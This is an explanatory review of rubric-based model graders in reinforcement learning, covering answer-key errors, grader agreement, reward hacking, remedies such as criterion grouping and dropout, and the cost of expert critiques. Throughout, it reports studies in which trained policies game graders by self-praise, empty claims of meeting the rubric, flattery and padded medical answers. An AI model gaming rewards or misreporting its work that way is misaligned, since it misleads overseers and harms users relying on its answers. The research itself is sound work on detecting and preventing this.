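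Hurried checking was one cause of the errors. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully. The exam also kept only questions that leading models failed, which raised the share of wrong answers. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong official answers, and the models solve 80% of the other 950. Of those 950 sound questions, 190 remain. Nearly all of the 50 faulty ones remain too, because a model that gives the true answer appears to fail, so the error rate rises from 5% to about 21%. Data companies that pay experts for tasks a model can't solve run the same risk.

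In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed every question in Humanity's Last Exam. They confirmed 668 questions without changes, corrected 1,143 and labelled 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Experts made the final decisions, but the reviewers used models' answers as one source of evidence, which may have biased some corrections towards the answers models tend to give. A grader that followed the original answer key would have agreed perfectly with the experts who wrote it, but would have marked some correct answers as wrong.

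When experts let a chatbot do part of the labelling, as the retail specialist did with task writing, the labels make a model grader look better than it is. If GDPval's experts had left a fifth of their verdicts to a chatbot that the grader agreed with 90% of the time, the grader's measured agreement would have risen from 66% to about 71%. Agreement among the experts would have slipped to about 70%, so the grader would seem to have caught up with them even though it had not improved.

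Some expert judgement is never recorded as a label, so a grader's agreement with it can't be measured. In GDPval, the experts considered structure, style and relevance as well as correctness. One psychologist in the study by Szymanski and colleagues preferred a short answer because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and extra information could cause needless worry. A rubric can ask for brevity, but the same length might be wrong for another reader. The psychologist noticed this concern only on reading the answer, and someone writing criteria in advance could easily have left it out. A grader can have a high macro-F1 and still miss such a concern, because macro-F1 covers only the written criteria.

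### What an average can establish

When a grader agrees with experts about as often as experts agree with one another, a developer can reasonably use it to compare models on similar answers. Random mistakes largely cancel out over a thousand answers, but consistent differences between graders remain. *EvidenceAgentBench* cites a benchmark on which replacing the grader changed the pass rates of three of four models by 9 to 22 percentage points. It also mentions two human reviewers whose scores for the same work differed by 0.79 standard deviations. Scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same grader, and even then self-preference can distort the ranking.

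Average agreement is weaker evidence that a grader can supply a training reward, because two graders with the same agreement rate can make errors that affect training very differently. If a grader scores every answer too high by the same amount, the error does no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score. But if it favours a particular feature, such as length or a confident tone, answers with that feature score higher than others, and training makes the feature more common.

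High average agreement also does not show that a grader catches rare, serious errors. If one medical answer in a hundred is dangerous, a grader that approves every dangerous answer loses only one percentage point of raw agreement. A random test of 1,000 answers would contain about ten dangerous ones, and a grader that caught all ten could still miss up to a quarter of dangerous answers in general, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it misses no more than 5%, the grader would have to catch about 60 out of 60, and experts would first have to find or write those 60 answers.

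## What goes wrong when a model is trained against a model grader?

A grader's accuracy depends on the answers it grades. Suppose one answer in a hundred praises itself, and a grader passes all such answers whatever they contain but judges every other answer correctly. Its accuracy on this mix is at least 99%. If training raises the share of self-praising answers to 60%, its accuracy could fall to 40%, although the grader has not changed.

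RL tends to raise that share. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a grader's score as

J = r + B + ε

where r is the true quality of the answer, B is whatever the grader adds for features it wrongly favours, and ε is random error. The policy can increase J by increasing either r or B, and praising an answer is easier than improving it.

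Nobody can observe r and B separately in normal training, so the team added a known bias. It trained the small model Qwen3-4B with GRPO. One grader scored each answer against a rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a certain feature: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a fixed layout. The team tried each feature on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to get the bonus, and its total reward kept rising while the rubric grader's score levelled off or fell. Without a bonus, training on HealthBench raised the policy's test score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, training lowered it to 36.1.

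The policy found a bonus sooner when good answers already tended to contain the rewarded feature. In the instruction-following runs, it began to exploit the particular words after about 116 steps, the layout after 301 and self-praise after 478. Early in training, the words were slightly more common in successful answers than in failed ones, while self-praise was clearly less common. The graders in the two runs without hacking had the same kind of planted fault. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy produced the rewarded feature too rarely to discover the bonus, but might have found it with more training. The absence of hacking in a run is therefore weak evidence that the grader has no faults.

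Even without a planted bias, a poor answer can get a high reward for two reasons. The grader may misapply the rubric, for example by accepting "open most days" as confirmation that a restaurant opens on Tuesday. A better grader can correct this error. The rubric may also omit something important, such as a penalty for putting the recommendation after three pages about veganism, and then even a grader that applies the rubric correctly can reward a poor answer.

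### When the grader misapplies the rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published by Scale AI researchers in May 2026, measures the two faults separately. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts, using model-generated rubrics. For each subject, it trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run. The *Rubrics as Rewards* experiments also used GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

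A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but played no part in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the previous check, and calculated

share rejected = weight of the new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

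If the grader newly credits criteria worth 20 points and every panel member rejects 13 of those points, the share is 65%. The measure leaves out any credit that even one panel member approves, so it is conservative.

| Training grader | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Share of new credits rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
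| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | Stayed at 19–28% |

With the weak grader, the medical policy improved at first. The panel's score for its answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. With the strong grader, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and then barely declined. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, got higher scores from the panel, but the share of rejected credits still climbed by about 25 points.

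The researchers also compared the graders with medical and science experts, on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. In medicine, macro-F1 was 0.763 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.802 for GPT-OSS-120B and between 0.797 and 0.809 for the panel members. The two training graders therefore differed by only 0.04 on ordinary answers, but sevenfold in wrong credits during training. The 15–21% that remained with the strong grader is also somewhat uncertain, because GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, and some of the panel's rejections may have been mistakes. The experts had marked answers by older GPT-4 models, so the comparison can't show whether the grader or the panel was right about the trained policies' answers.

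GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each of the 53,447 wrong credits in the four runs, and a smaller model sorted them into three kinds of error:

| Error | Share | How it might look in the dinner example |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the address and opening hours, and the reply gives only the address |
| Treating something unstated as if it were stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks which dishes are vegan, and the reply calls the restaurant "plant-friendly" |
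| Accepting a near match | 29.4% | The criterion asks about Tuesday night, and the reply discusses evening opening in general |

The proportions hardly changed during training and were similar for both graders and both subjects. The stronger grader made the same kinds of mistakes as the weaker one, but less often.

### Credit for content that is not there

A model grader sometimes gives credit to an answer that contains nothing the criterion requires. Fan and Yoon (2026) call this vacuous credit in *MetaRubric*. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the reply to ask where the patient lives. The reply says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met.

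To find out how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied a particular criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general remarks and left the required content in place, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Removing the required content therefore made surprisingly little difference. GPT-5.5 may have left traces of that content in some answers, but it would have had to do so very often to explain the result.

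Such errors can change which answers GRPO reinforces. In the dinner example, answer 4 only asked what kind of food the friend likes, and it earned 4 points. If the grader wrongly credited it with naming a restaurant and confirming that the restaurant is open on Tuesday, it would get 12 points, the highest score of the four, and the update would favour it even though it recommends nothing.

A policy can also earn credit by asserting that it has done the work. *OPD Before RL* reports on a policy that was asked to derive a formula from statistical physics. The policy described the derivation instead of giving it, said that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader, Qwen3-32B, gave it full marks. A second policy, prepared differently, wrote out actual formulas and scored 0.648.

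After 600 steps of RL, a keyword search flagged claims of this kind in 75.2% of the first policy's answers and 1.7% of the second's. The researchers had Qwen3-32B mark the flagged answers again, with instructions not to give credit for claims of correctness alone. The first policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second's only from 0.894 to 0.889. The grader could evidently recognise an empty claim once its instructions covered the problem. Clearer instructions are therefore an easy precaution, but the researchers used them here to re-mark finished answers, and a policy in training might learn to exploit them too.

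The difference between the two policies probably began before RL. The first had learned to imitate complete answers by a larger model that could see the rubric and was told to maximise the score. If some of those answers included boasts about meeting the requirements, RL could have amplified the habit. The second was trained by on-policy distillation, in which it wrote its own answers and learned to match the probabilities that the larger model gave to each possible next word. Removing the instruction to maximise the score did not fix the first policy, which then produced outlines that earned credit without the required content.

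### When the rubric omits what matters

A strong grader reduces misreadings, but the Scale AI experiments show that its policy can still get worse. The researchers had the three panel models compare answers by the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with answers by the untrained model. With the rubric in front of them, the panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7:

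| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

One possible reason is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer but can hardly list every way it might mislead. During training, the policy's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. They met more of the criteria that reward content and did slightly worse on the others. Longer answers also contained more false claims. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test whether different weights would have prevented the decline.

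Much of a rubric score reflects knowing the criteria. When the untrained medical model was given the criteria in its instructions, its score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.75, about twice the best score achieved by training with the weak grader. The model could already supply most of the required content, so during RL it was largely learning to guess which items to include.

The comparison without rubrics may, however, have favoured the untrained model's shorter answers. The panel was instructed to count false claims, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate, which is reasonable for medicine. The loss also depended on the questions. On HealthBench conversations, the overall decline in the same kind of comparison was only 0.24 points.

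### Why adding up points can make answers worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal but attributes it to how the reward combines the criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics in three separate runs, with the usual weighted sum as the reward. They then tested it on HealthBench, scoring the conversation-specific criteria (coverage) separately from the consensus criteria (appropriateness). Training did not use the consensus criteria, which include whether an emergency referral is clear.

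Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With an 8-billion-parameter model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the drop came early. When the researchers repeated the smaller model's runs, appropriateness fell about 20 points in the first 50 of 300 steps. A developer who looked only at coverage, the figure that published work usually reports, would have considered the training a success.

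One test message read "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

A weighted sum encourages this because each criterion is worth a fixed number of points, however easy it is to meet. A criterion with weight w that the policy meets with probability p adds p·w to the expected score. One training rubric concerns a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. It gives 10 points for listing urgent warning signs and 8 for stating that the pain followed the accident, which the user has just said. Suppose the policy lists the right warning signs 10% of the time and restates the accident 50% of the time. Restating it every time would add 4 points on average, and the policy can learn to do that without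 any medical knowledge.

The researchers found this incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and rescored them on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by 0.9, and adding an unnecessary, risky test changed it by 0.3. Paraphrasing an answer added about 1 point, so the effects of the deletion and the added test are too small to distinguish from noise.

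Their remedy is to give credit only when a response meets every criterion in a group. If the accident and the warning signs form one group worth 18 points, and the policy restates the accident 50% of the time and, independently, gets the warning signs right 10% of the time, the expected score is 18 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.9. Always restating the accident then adds 0.9 points, compared with 4 under the ordinary sum. Once the policy does that, raising the chance of correct warning signs from 10% to 60% adds 9 points instead of 5.

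The full method, ProRubric, has a model rewrite each rubric as two to five groups. Each group ends with a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. The researchers also tried grouping the original criteria without changing their wording, and made several changes that left the sum in place:

| Reward for Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
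| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Points added up, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Points added up, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, with one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Points added up, plus one criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric, plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

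Grouping the original criteria reversed about a third of the fall. A single overall mark did slightly better, which fits the results of the *Rubrics as Rewards* experiments. The lower limit cut answer length by 42% but did not help, so length alone does not explain the fall. A strong penalty for moving away from the original model brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but only because the policy learned very little.

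The last two rows suggest that omissions also matter. Adding one criterion, which requires the policy to answer the question, stay on topic and suit the user, helped almost as much as grouping did. The researchers leave it out of ProRubric because it nearly duplicates the physicians' criteria. For a developer, though, the natural conclusion is to use both grouping and the added criterion.

Grouping criteria can also cause grading errors, because graders often credit a compound criterion when an answer meets only part of it. Splitting the criterion would make this mistake less likely, but it would also let the policy collect points for the easy part alone. Developers therefore have to choose between criteria that are simple to grade and rewards that are hard to accumulate with trivial content. ProRubric still adds up points across its groups, and its answers were about three times as long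 as the untrained model's.

No version of RL in the table restored the model's original appropriateness score. A model trained to imitate example answers from the same collection of rubrics and prompts did better, scoring 66.3 on appropriateness and about as well as ProRubric on coverage. Each example was the highest-scoring of six answers under the rubric. Choosing among a few finished answers evidently left far less room to exploit the rubric than hundreds of steps of RL. However, the 8-billion-parameter version of the imitation model lost 12 points on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

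### Why the damage differed between fields

The researchers also trained policies for science, dialogue and writing. To compare fields, they scored answers on four general criteria: whether the answer addresses the main request first, suits the user's situation, avoids unhelpful or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The table gives the change from the untrained model in points out of 100. Its last column shows how much of the ordinary reward an answer received for merely naming a relevant item.

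| Field | Points added up | ProRubric | Reward for naming an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 |

Dialogue answers still got worse, but much less than those in medicine, and the dialogue rubrics gave about a third as much credit for a bare mention. In writing, that credit was too small to distinguish from zero. Science doesn't fit this explanation, because its criteria require real derivations and naming an item earned no credit, yet answers still got worse. The rubrics in all four fields also rewarded correct material that nobody had requested, which seems to have made the science answers more complete but less focused.

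The writing rubrics also rewarded extra material, so it is unclear why writing improved. The researchers suggest that the policy may have worked the additions into the text instead of appending them. The untrained model also had the most room to improve in writing, where it scored 38.9, compared with 45.6 to 52.2 in the other fields.

In both this study and Scale AI's, models scored the trained policies' answers and no clinician assessed them. The grades from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main grader in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, agree with physicians' grades nearly as well as physicians' grades agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on HealthBench's own measure). But the measured fall in medical appropriateness depended heavily on the grader. It was 28 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers, 19 with GPT-5.6-luna, and only 8 with a model from the same family as the training grader.

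Both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna also preferred the untrained medical model in blind comparisons without a rubric, so training does seem to have made the medical answers worse. In science, the two graders disagreed almost completely. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in about 1% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently favoured the trained model's extra detail despite the added length, and only a scientist could judge whether the detail justified it.

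### Remedies that leave the rubric in place

Grouping changes how the reward combines the criteria, whereas Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random selection of criteria from the reward at every step. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and every 20 steps they also scored the answers with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per word. With the full rubric, Claude's scores for an 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising.

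Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and lists of placeholders. A habit such as opening with a tidy summary can satisfy the criterion "well organised" on every prompt, so a fixed rubric rewards it at every step. If half of the steps omit that criterion, the habit is rewarded only half as often.

Suppose one answer leads its group by 10 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 10 because of five criteria worth 2 points each. If dropout removes each criterion with a 50% chance, both lead by 5 points on average. The first lead is always either 0 or 10, with a standard deviation of 5. The standard deviation of the second is only 2.2, because some of its five criteria nearly always remain. Dropout therefore makes the reward less dependable for an answer that relies on one trick. Yang and colleagues offer this argument as an intuition and do not claim to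 have established the mechanism. All answers to the same prompt must be scored on the same remaining criteria, or their scores would not be comparable.

The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies, as percentages:

| Criteria removed | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
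| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the policy trained on full rubrics lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600, and the one trained with half the criteria lost 16.4. The medical gains are small and come from only one run per setting, so they need confirmation. Removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none, perhaps because the remaining ones no longer covered every aspect of quality.

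Near-duplicate criteria in some rubrics weaken the method. If two criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried removing similar criteria together, which improved Claude's scores further in both subjects and at all three model sizes. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the policy's answers had the opposite effect, and in medicine it led to a lower score late in training than the unchanged rubric did. Changing the weights had not helped in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* either.

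Fan and Yoon address vacuous credit by having the grader give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so an answer that omits the content should get little credit even if the grader scores the criterion as satisfied. Their system also rewrites unclear criteria and adjusts the criterion weights during training. Qwen3-4B trained with this system scored 13.02 for accuracy on the hardest part of HealthBench, compared with 10.56 with ordinary GRPO.

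Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.22 points, so they accounted for only part of that gain. A different version of the update rule, with none of these additions, reached 13.28. The full system did best in most of Fan and Yoon's other comparisons, but they ran each setting only once. The evidence from the deletion test that vacuous credit exists is therefore stronger than the evidence from training that these checks fix it.

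A developer can also stop training before the decline, which doesn't require refreshing the grader with new expert feedback. In the dropout experiments, stopping at the right step would have helped more than removing criteria. The medical policy trained on the full rubric had a best score of 31.2, while the late average with dropout was 30.1. As with training on majority votes, a developer cannot tell from the reward when to stop. Regular checks by a stronger grader can show this, but they cost more.

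The Scale AI researchers propose a cheaper signal that uses only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, let it write answers, and measure how probable those same answers are with and without the rubric:

gap = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, rubric)]

Here p is the probability that the policy assigns to each piece of the answer. The gap is usually negative, and it approaches zero as the policy comes to write as though it had seen the rubric. In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak grader, the gap stopped closing midway through training, when the policy had stopped improving but its reward was still rising. However, the gap can't detect omissions in the rubric, because a policy that writes exactly as the rubric asks will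 leave out the same things.

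## How much expert judgement is still needed?

Stopping RL before quality declines limits both the damage from a weak grader and how much the policy can improve. A developer who wants to go further can have an expert correct the grader and then resume training. The cost depends mainly on how many answers the expert has to read.

### Correcting the grader during training

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, by Christine Ye and Joe Benton, measures this cost with the following loop:

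1. A weak grader, which is the same model that the policy started from, supplies the reward for RL.
2. Training pauses when the expert's scores for the policy's answers begin to fall.
3. The expert writes critiques of the policy's latest answers.
4. The researchers update the grader with the critiques, and training resumes.

Ye and Benton tried the loop on two tasks that no program can mark. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the first experiment for a proposed AI safety project. A plan had to specify the models, data and measurements in enough detail for someone to carry it out in about a week. Stronger models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, critiqued each answer and scored it out of 100 in place of human experts.

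To find out how much improvement was possible, the researchers also trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of that gain the methods that used fewer expert grades achieved, and how many grades they needed compared with direct training.

| Method | Stories: share of the gain | Stories: expert grades | Plans: share of the gain | Plans: expert grades |
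|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak grader, never updated | 8% | Only to decide when to stop | 39% | Only to decide when to stop |
| New instructions for the grader | Up to 35% | 1/50 | Up to 35% | 1/30 |
| Fine-tuning the grader, less feedback | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 1/10 |
| Fine-tuning the grader, more feedback | 100% | 1/3 | 100% | More than in the row above |

Changing the instructions means giving the grader a rubric, or examples of the expert's grading, without altering its parameters. This clearly helped with stories, but for plans it did no better than leaving the grader unchanged. Most of the benefit came from the first update. By later updates, the policy had learned to get high grades from the grader, and rewording the instructions could not make the grading reliable again.

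The new instructions needed few critiques but many scores. Ten graded stories were enough to write a rubric, but the researchers wrote 20 rubrics at a time and used about 800 graded stories to find the three that agreed best with the expert. The expert then graded about 100 more stories at each check for declining quality.

Fine-tuning trains the grader to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. The fine-tuned graders were harder to exploit, so the researchers updated them every few hundred steps, without waiting for the expert's scores to fall. But fine-tuning needs a large first batch, because training on a small number of stories made the grader agree with the expert less than before.

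The expert also has to read answers from the partly trained model. When the researchers restarted the story training from the beginning, a grader that had seen critiques only of the untrained model's stories did not produce the full gain, but graders that had also learned from later stories did. A developer therefore can't buy all the expert feedback in advance, which fits the stop-and-start work that data companies' contractors describe.

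### Why critiques worked better than scores

Ye and Benton also trained a grader on the expert's scores alone, using as many graded stories as the best fine-tuned grader had seen. The policy learned to exploit this grader within 200 steps of every update. But a grader trained on the critiques alone did as well as one trained on both scores and critiques.

A grader given only a score has to guess the reason for it. If a story gets 55 because its ending is a cliché, the grader could attribute the low score to the story's length, gloomy subject or first-person narrator, and a policy could then raise its reward by writing cheerful stories with clichéd endings. A critique that names the ending rules out most of these guesses. Scores are also noisy. When Claude Opus 4.1 graded the same story several times, its scores typically varied by four or five points.

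However, the grader trained on scores also output a number directly, while the others wrote out an assessment first, so part of their advantage may come from reasoning before scoring.

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a process in which annotators criticise a model's description of a video, and the model then writes the final description from their comments. To be useful, a critique has to be accurate, cover every error and explain how to correct each one. If an annotator overlooks a mistake, it will probably remain in the final text, which gives annotators a reason to be thorough.

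### Agreement with the expert is not enough

Developers would like to know whether a grader is good enough before they spend money on training. Ye and Benton derive an approximate answer. One small training step changes the expert's average score by about

ΔJ ≈ η · E[R · A]

Here R is the expert's score for an answer, A is the advantage computed from the weak grader's scores, η is the step size, and E is the average over prompts and answers. If the weak grader tends to give higher scores to the answers the expert prefers, the result is positive and the policy should improve.

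In practice, the estimate was too optimistic and mostly predicted improvement, even when the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suggest that policies can deteriorate suddenly, for example by becoming incoherent or writing far too much, which a formula for small steps does not capture. Agreement was still useful for choosing between graders built in the same way, but measuring it reliably took about 1,000 expert grades, and agreement declined as the policy learned to exploit the grader.

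### What these savings would mean for human experts

The method that used about 3,000 expert grades for stories needed a fiftieth as many as direct training, so direct training would need roughly 150,000. Achieving the full gain would then take about 50,000 critiques. If a human editor spent 15 minutes on each, the work would take 12,500 hours and cost about $1.1 million at Mercor's average rate of $85 an hour. Achieving 80% of the gain would take about 7,500 critiques and cost about $160,000.

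A large laboratory could afford either sum for an important task. But it would probably have to pay again for other kinds of writing, and some answers take much longer to assess than a short story. If each critique took an hour, as a comparison did for GDPval's experts, 50,000 critiques would cost more than $4 million.

These estimates assume that people are as easy to learn from as Claude Opus, which is doubtful. A single model provided all the feedback for each task, whereas human experts often disagree with one another. The same model also judged the results, so "100% of the gain" means the policy satisfied Claude Opus as well as direct training did. Human editors might have preferred different stories. The researchers acknowledge that a model simplifies a real expert. They also ran each method only once or twice. Their results are good evidence that frequent critiques can keep a weak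 grader useful, but they don't reliably show how many critiques a human expert would have to write.

### Spreading critiques over more data

Another way to save expert time is to collect critiques for a small part of the data and teach a model to apply the same standards to the rest. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this at Tsinghua University in *EnGRICH*, using 60,000 pairs of answers with the better answer in each pair labelled. Only 12,000 of the pairs also had a human critique.

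A grader that learns only from the labels can be right for the wrong reason. For example, a proof grader might predict the expert's score but mark a correct step as wrong. With only two possible answers, guessing is also right half the time.

Li and colleagues trained a helper model on the human critiques. For each pair, the helper lists the points that a sound assessment should make, then checks the grader's critique against them. It marks each point as covered, missing or incorrect, and calculates

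q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m, u and e are the numbers of covered, missing and incorrect points. If a critique covers two points out of three and leaves out the third, q is 0.80. If it gets the third point wrong instead, q is 0.67. The grader receives no reward for choosing the worse answer. For choosing the better one, it receives 1 plus a bonus that rises with q. This is similar to DeepSeekMath-V2's use of a second grader to check critiques of proofs, except that the critic's standards come from ordinary written comments.

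The helper also steps in when every attempt to judge a pair fails, since equal rewards would normally produce no update. It lists the points the grader missed, without revealing the correct choice, and the grader judges the pair again. If the new attempt succeeds, it replaces a failed one and the grader can be updated. After training, the grader works without the helper.

With Google's Gemma3-12B as the grader, average accuracy on seven tests was 70.3%, compared with 67.4% for a grader trained only on the labels. The gain for a smaller Qwen model was similar. The bonus for sound reasons reduced the share of the Gemma grader's correct choices that rested on unreliable critiques from 25.8% to 17.1%.

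Training with the better grader also produced a better policy. A small Qwen model initially scored 84.8% on following precise instructions. After 100 training steps, it scored 83.7% with the label-only grader and 87.1% with the EnGRICH grader. These runs were too short to show whether the grader would resist reward hacking over longer training.

Adding human critiques kept improving the results, up to the full 12,000. But models provided some of the extra supervision. Qwen3.7-Max, a larger model, turned the human comments into lists of points and labelled the examples used to train the helper to check those points. GPT-5.5 then judged whether the finished critiques were reliable. The tests covered general assistance, code, mathematics, safety and writing, so they do not show whether a few thousand critiques from physicians would work as well in medicine.

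### Reading what a reward model has learned

Expert time can also go into inspecting the reward itself. A reward model trained on comparisons outputs only a number, so a developer can't easily tell which qualities it favours. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe a method from OpenAI called ARGO, which writes a readable rubric that imitates the reward model:

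1. A language model proposes several rubrics.
2. A model grader uses each rubric to compare pairs of answers.
3. Rubrics score higher if the grader's preferences match those of the reward model.
4. RL makes the language model more likely to write high-scoring rubrics, and it receives notes on which earlier attempts worked.

OpenAI applied ARGO to two reward models, one that had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and one that had learned from experts in OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the ordinary users' reward model placed relevance and usable material, such as code or lists, above accuracy. It described such material as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies" occurred. It also favoured answers that confidently accepted the user's assumptions. The experts' rubric gave more weight to accuracy and exact instructions, and penalised false claims to have done something,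 such as sending an email.

A policy trained on the first reward model could learn to flatter users and hide its uncertainty. Someone who reads the rubric can notice this risk before training begins. Another reward model, for web pages, preferred a page with a better layout even though some of its buttons were broken. One possible remedy is to add a test of whether the page works.

The difference between the rubrics may not come entirely from expertise, because the two groups had also seen different prompts and answers. A rubric also does not fully describe a reward model. Graders using the rubrics for ordinary users agreed with the corresponding reward model on about 76% of new comparisons, and the remaining 24% could reflect unidentified preferences. ARGO is therefore more useful for finding problems in a reward model than for proving that it has none. Sodhi and colleagues also do not know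 whether removing an unwanted preference from the rubric and training on the edited version would reliably improve a policy.

### Helping people to find errors

All these methods assume that the expert can recognise a good answer. As answers become longer and more technical, experts may need help to judge them. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test of such help at OpenAI. Labellers looked for flaws in summaries of stories and articles. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques written by a model, which they could accept, edit or ignore.

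With help, the labellers found about 50% more flaws, although most of the additional ones were minor. They might also have accepted false criticisms, so the researchers had people write misleading summaries with a deliberate flaw. Labellers found that flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with help. The summaries' writers considered about the same share of the labellers' criticisms valid in both cases, 73% without help and 71% with it.

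More than half of the planted flaws still went unnoticed. The task was also easier to supervise than most expert work, because everything needed to check a summary was in the original text. Saunders and colleagues also found that the model could sometimes detect that an answer was flawed without being able to explain the flaw, and this gap did not clearly close in larger models. An expert who relies on the written critiques would get no help with those flaws.

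Help from AI can also make experts less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a machine-learning paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the paper's original reviewers, who worked without the critique, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The average fell only from 5.75 to 5.25, but most of the disagreement disappeared. The four may have been right to agree, or the critique may have drawn them all towards the same view.

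One paper is too little evidence to choose between these explanations, but shared critiques pose a clear risk to training data. If a critique misses an error, four experts may all miss it, and their labels will then make a model grader look more accurate than it is, just as chatbot-written labels do.

Some experts, by contrast, do not rely on the model at all. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), specialists in computer science and psychology were supposed to supervise an AI that graded student tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which saves no time. After discussing it, they found it more practical to check selected tests, such as those where a student had failed by a few points.

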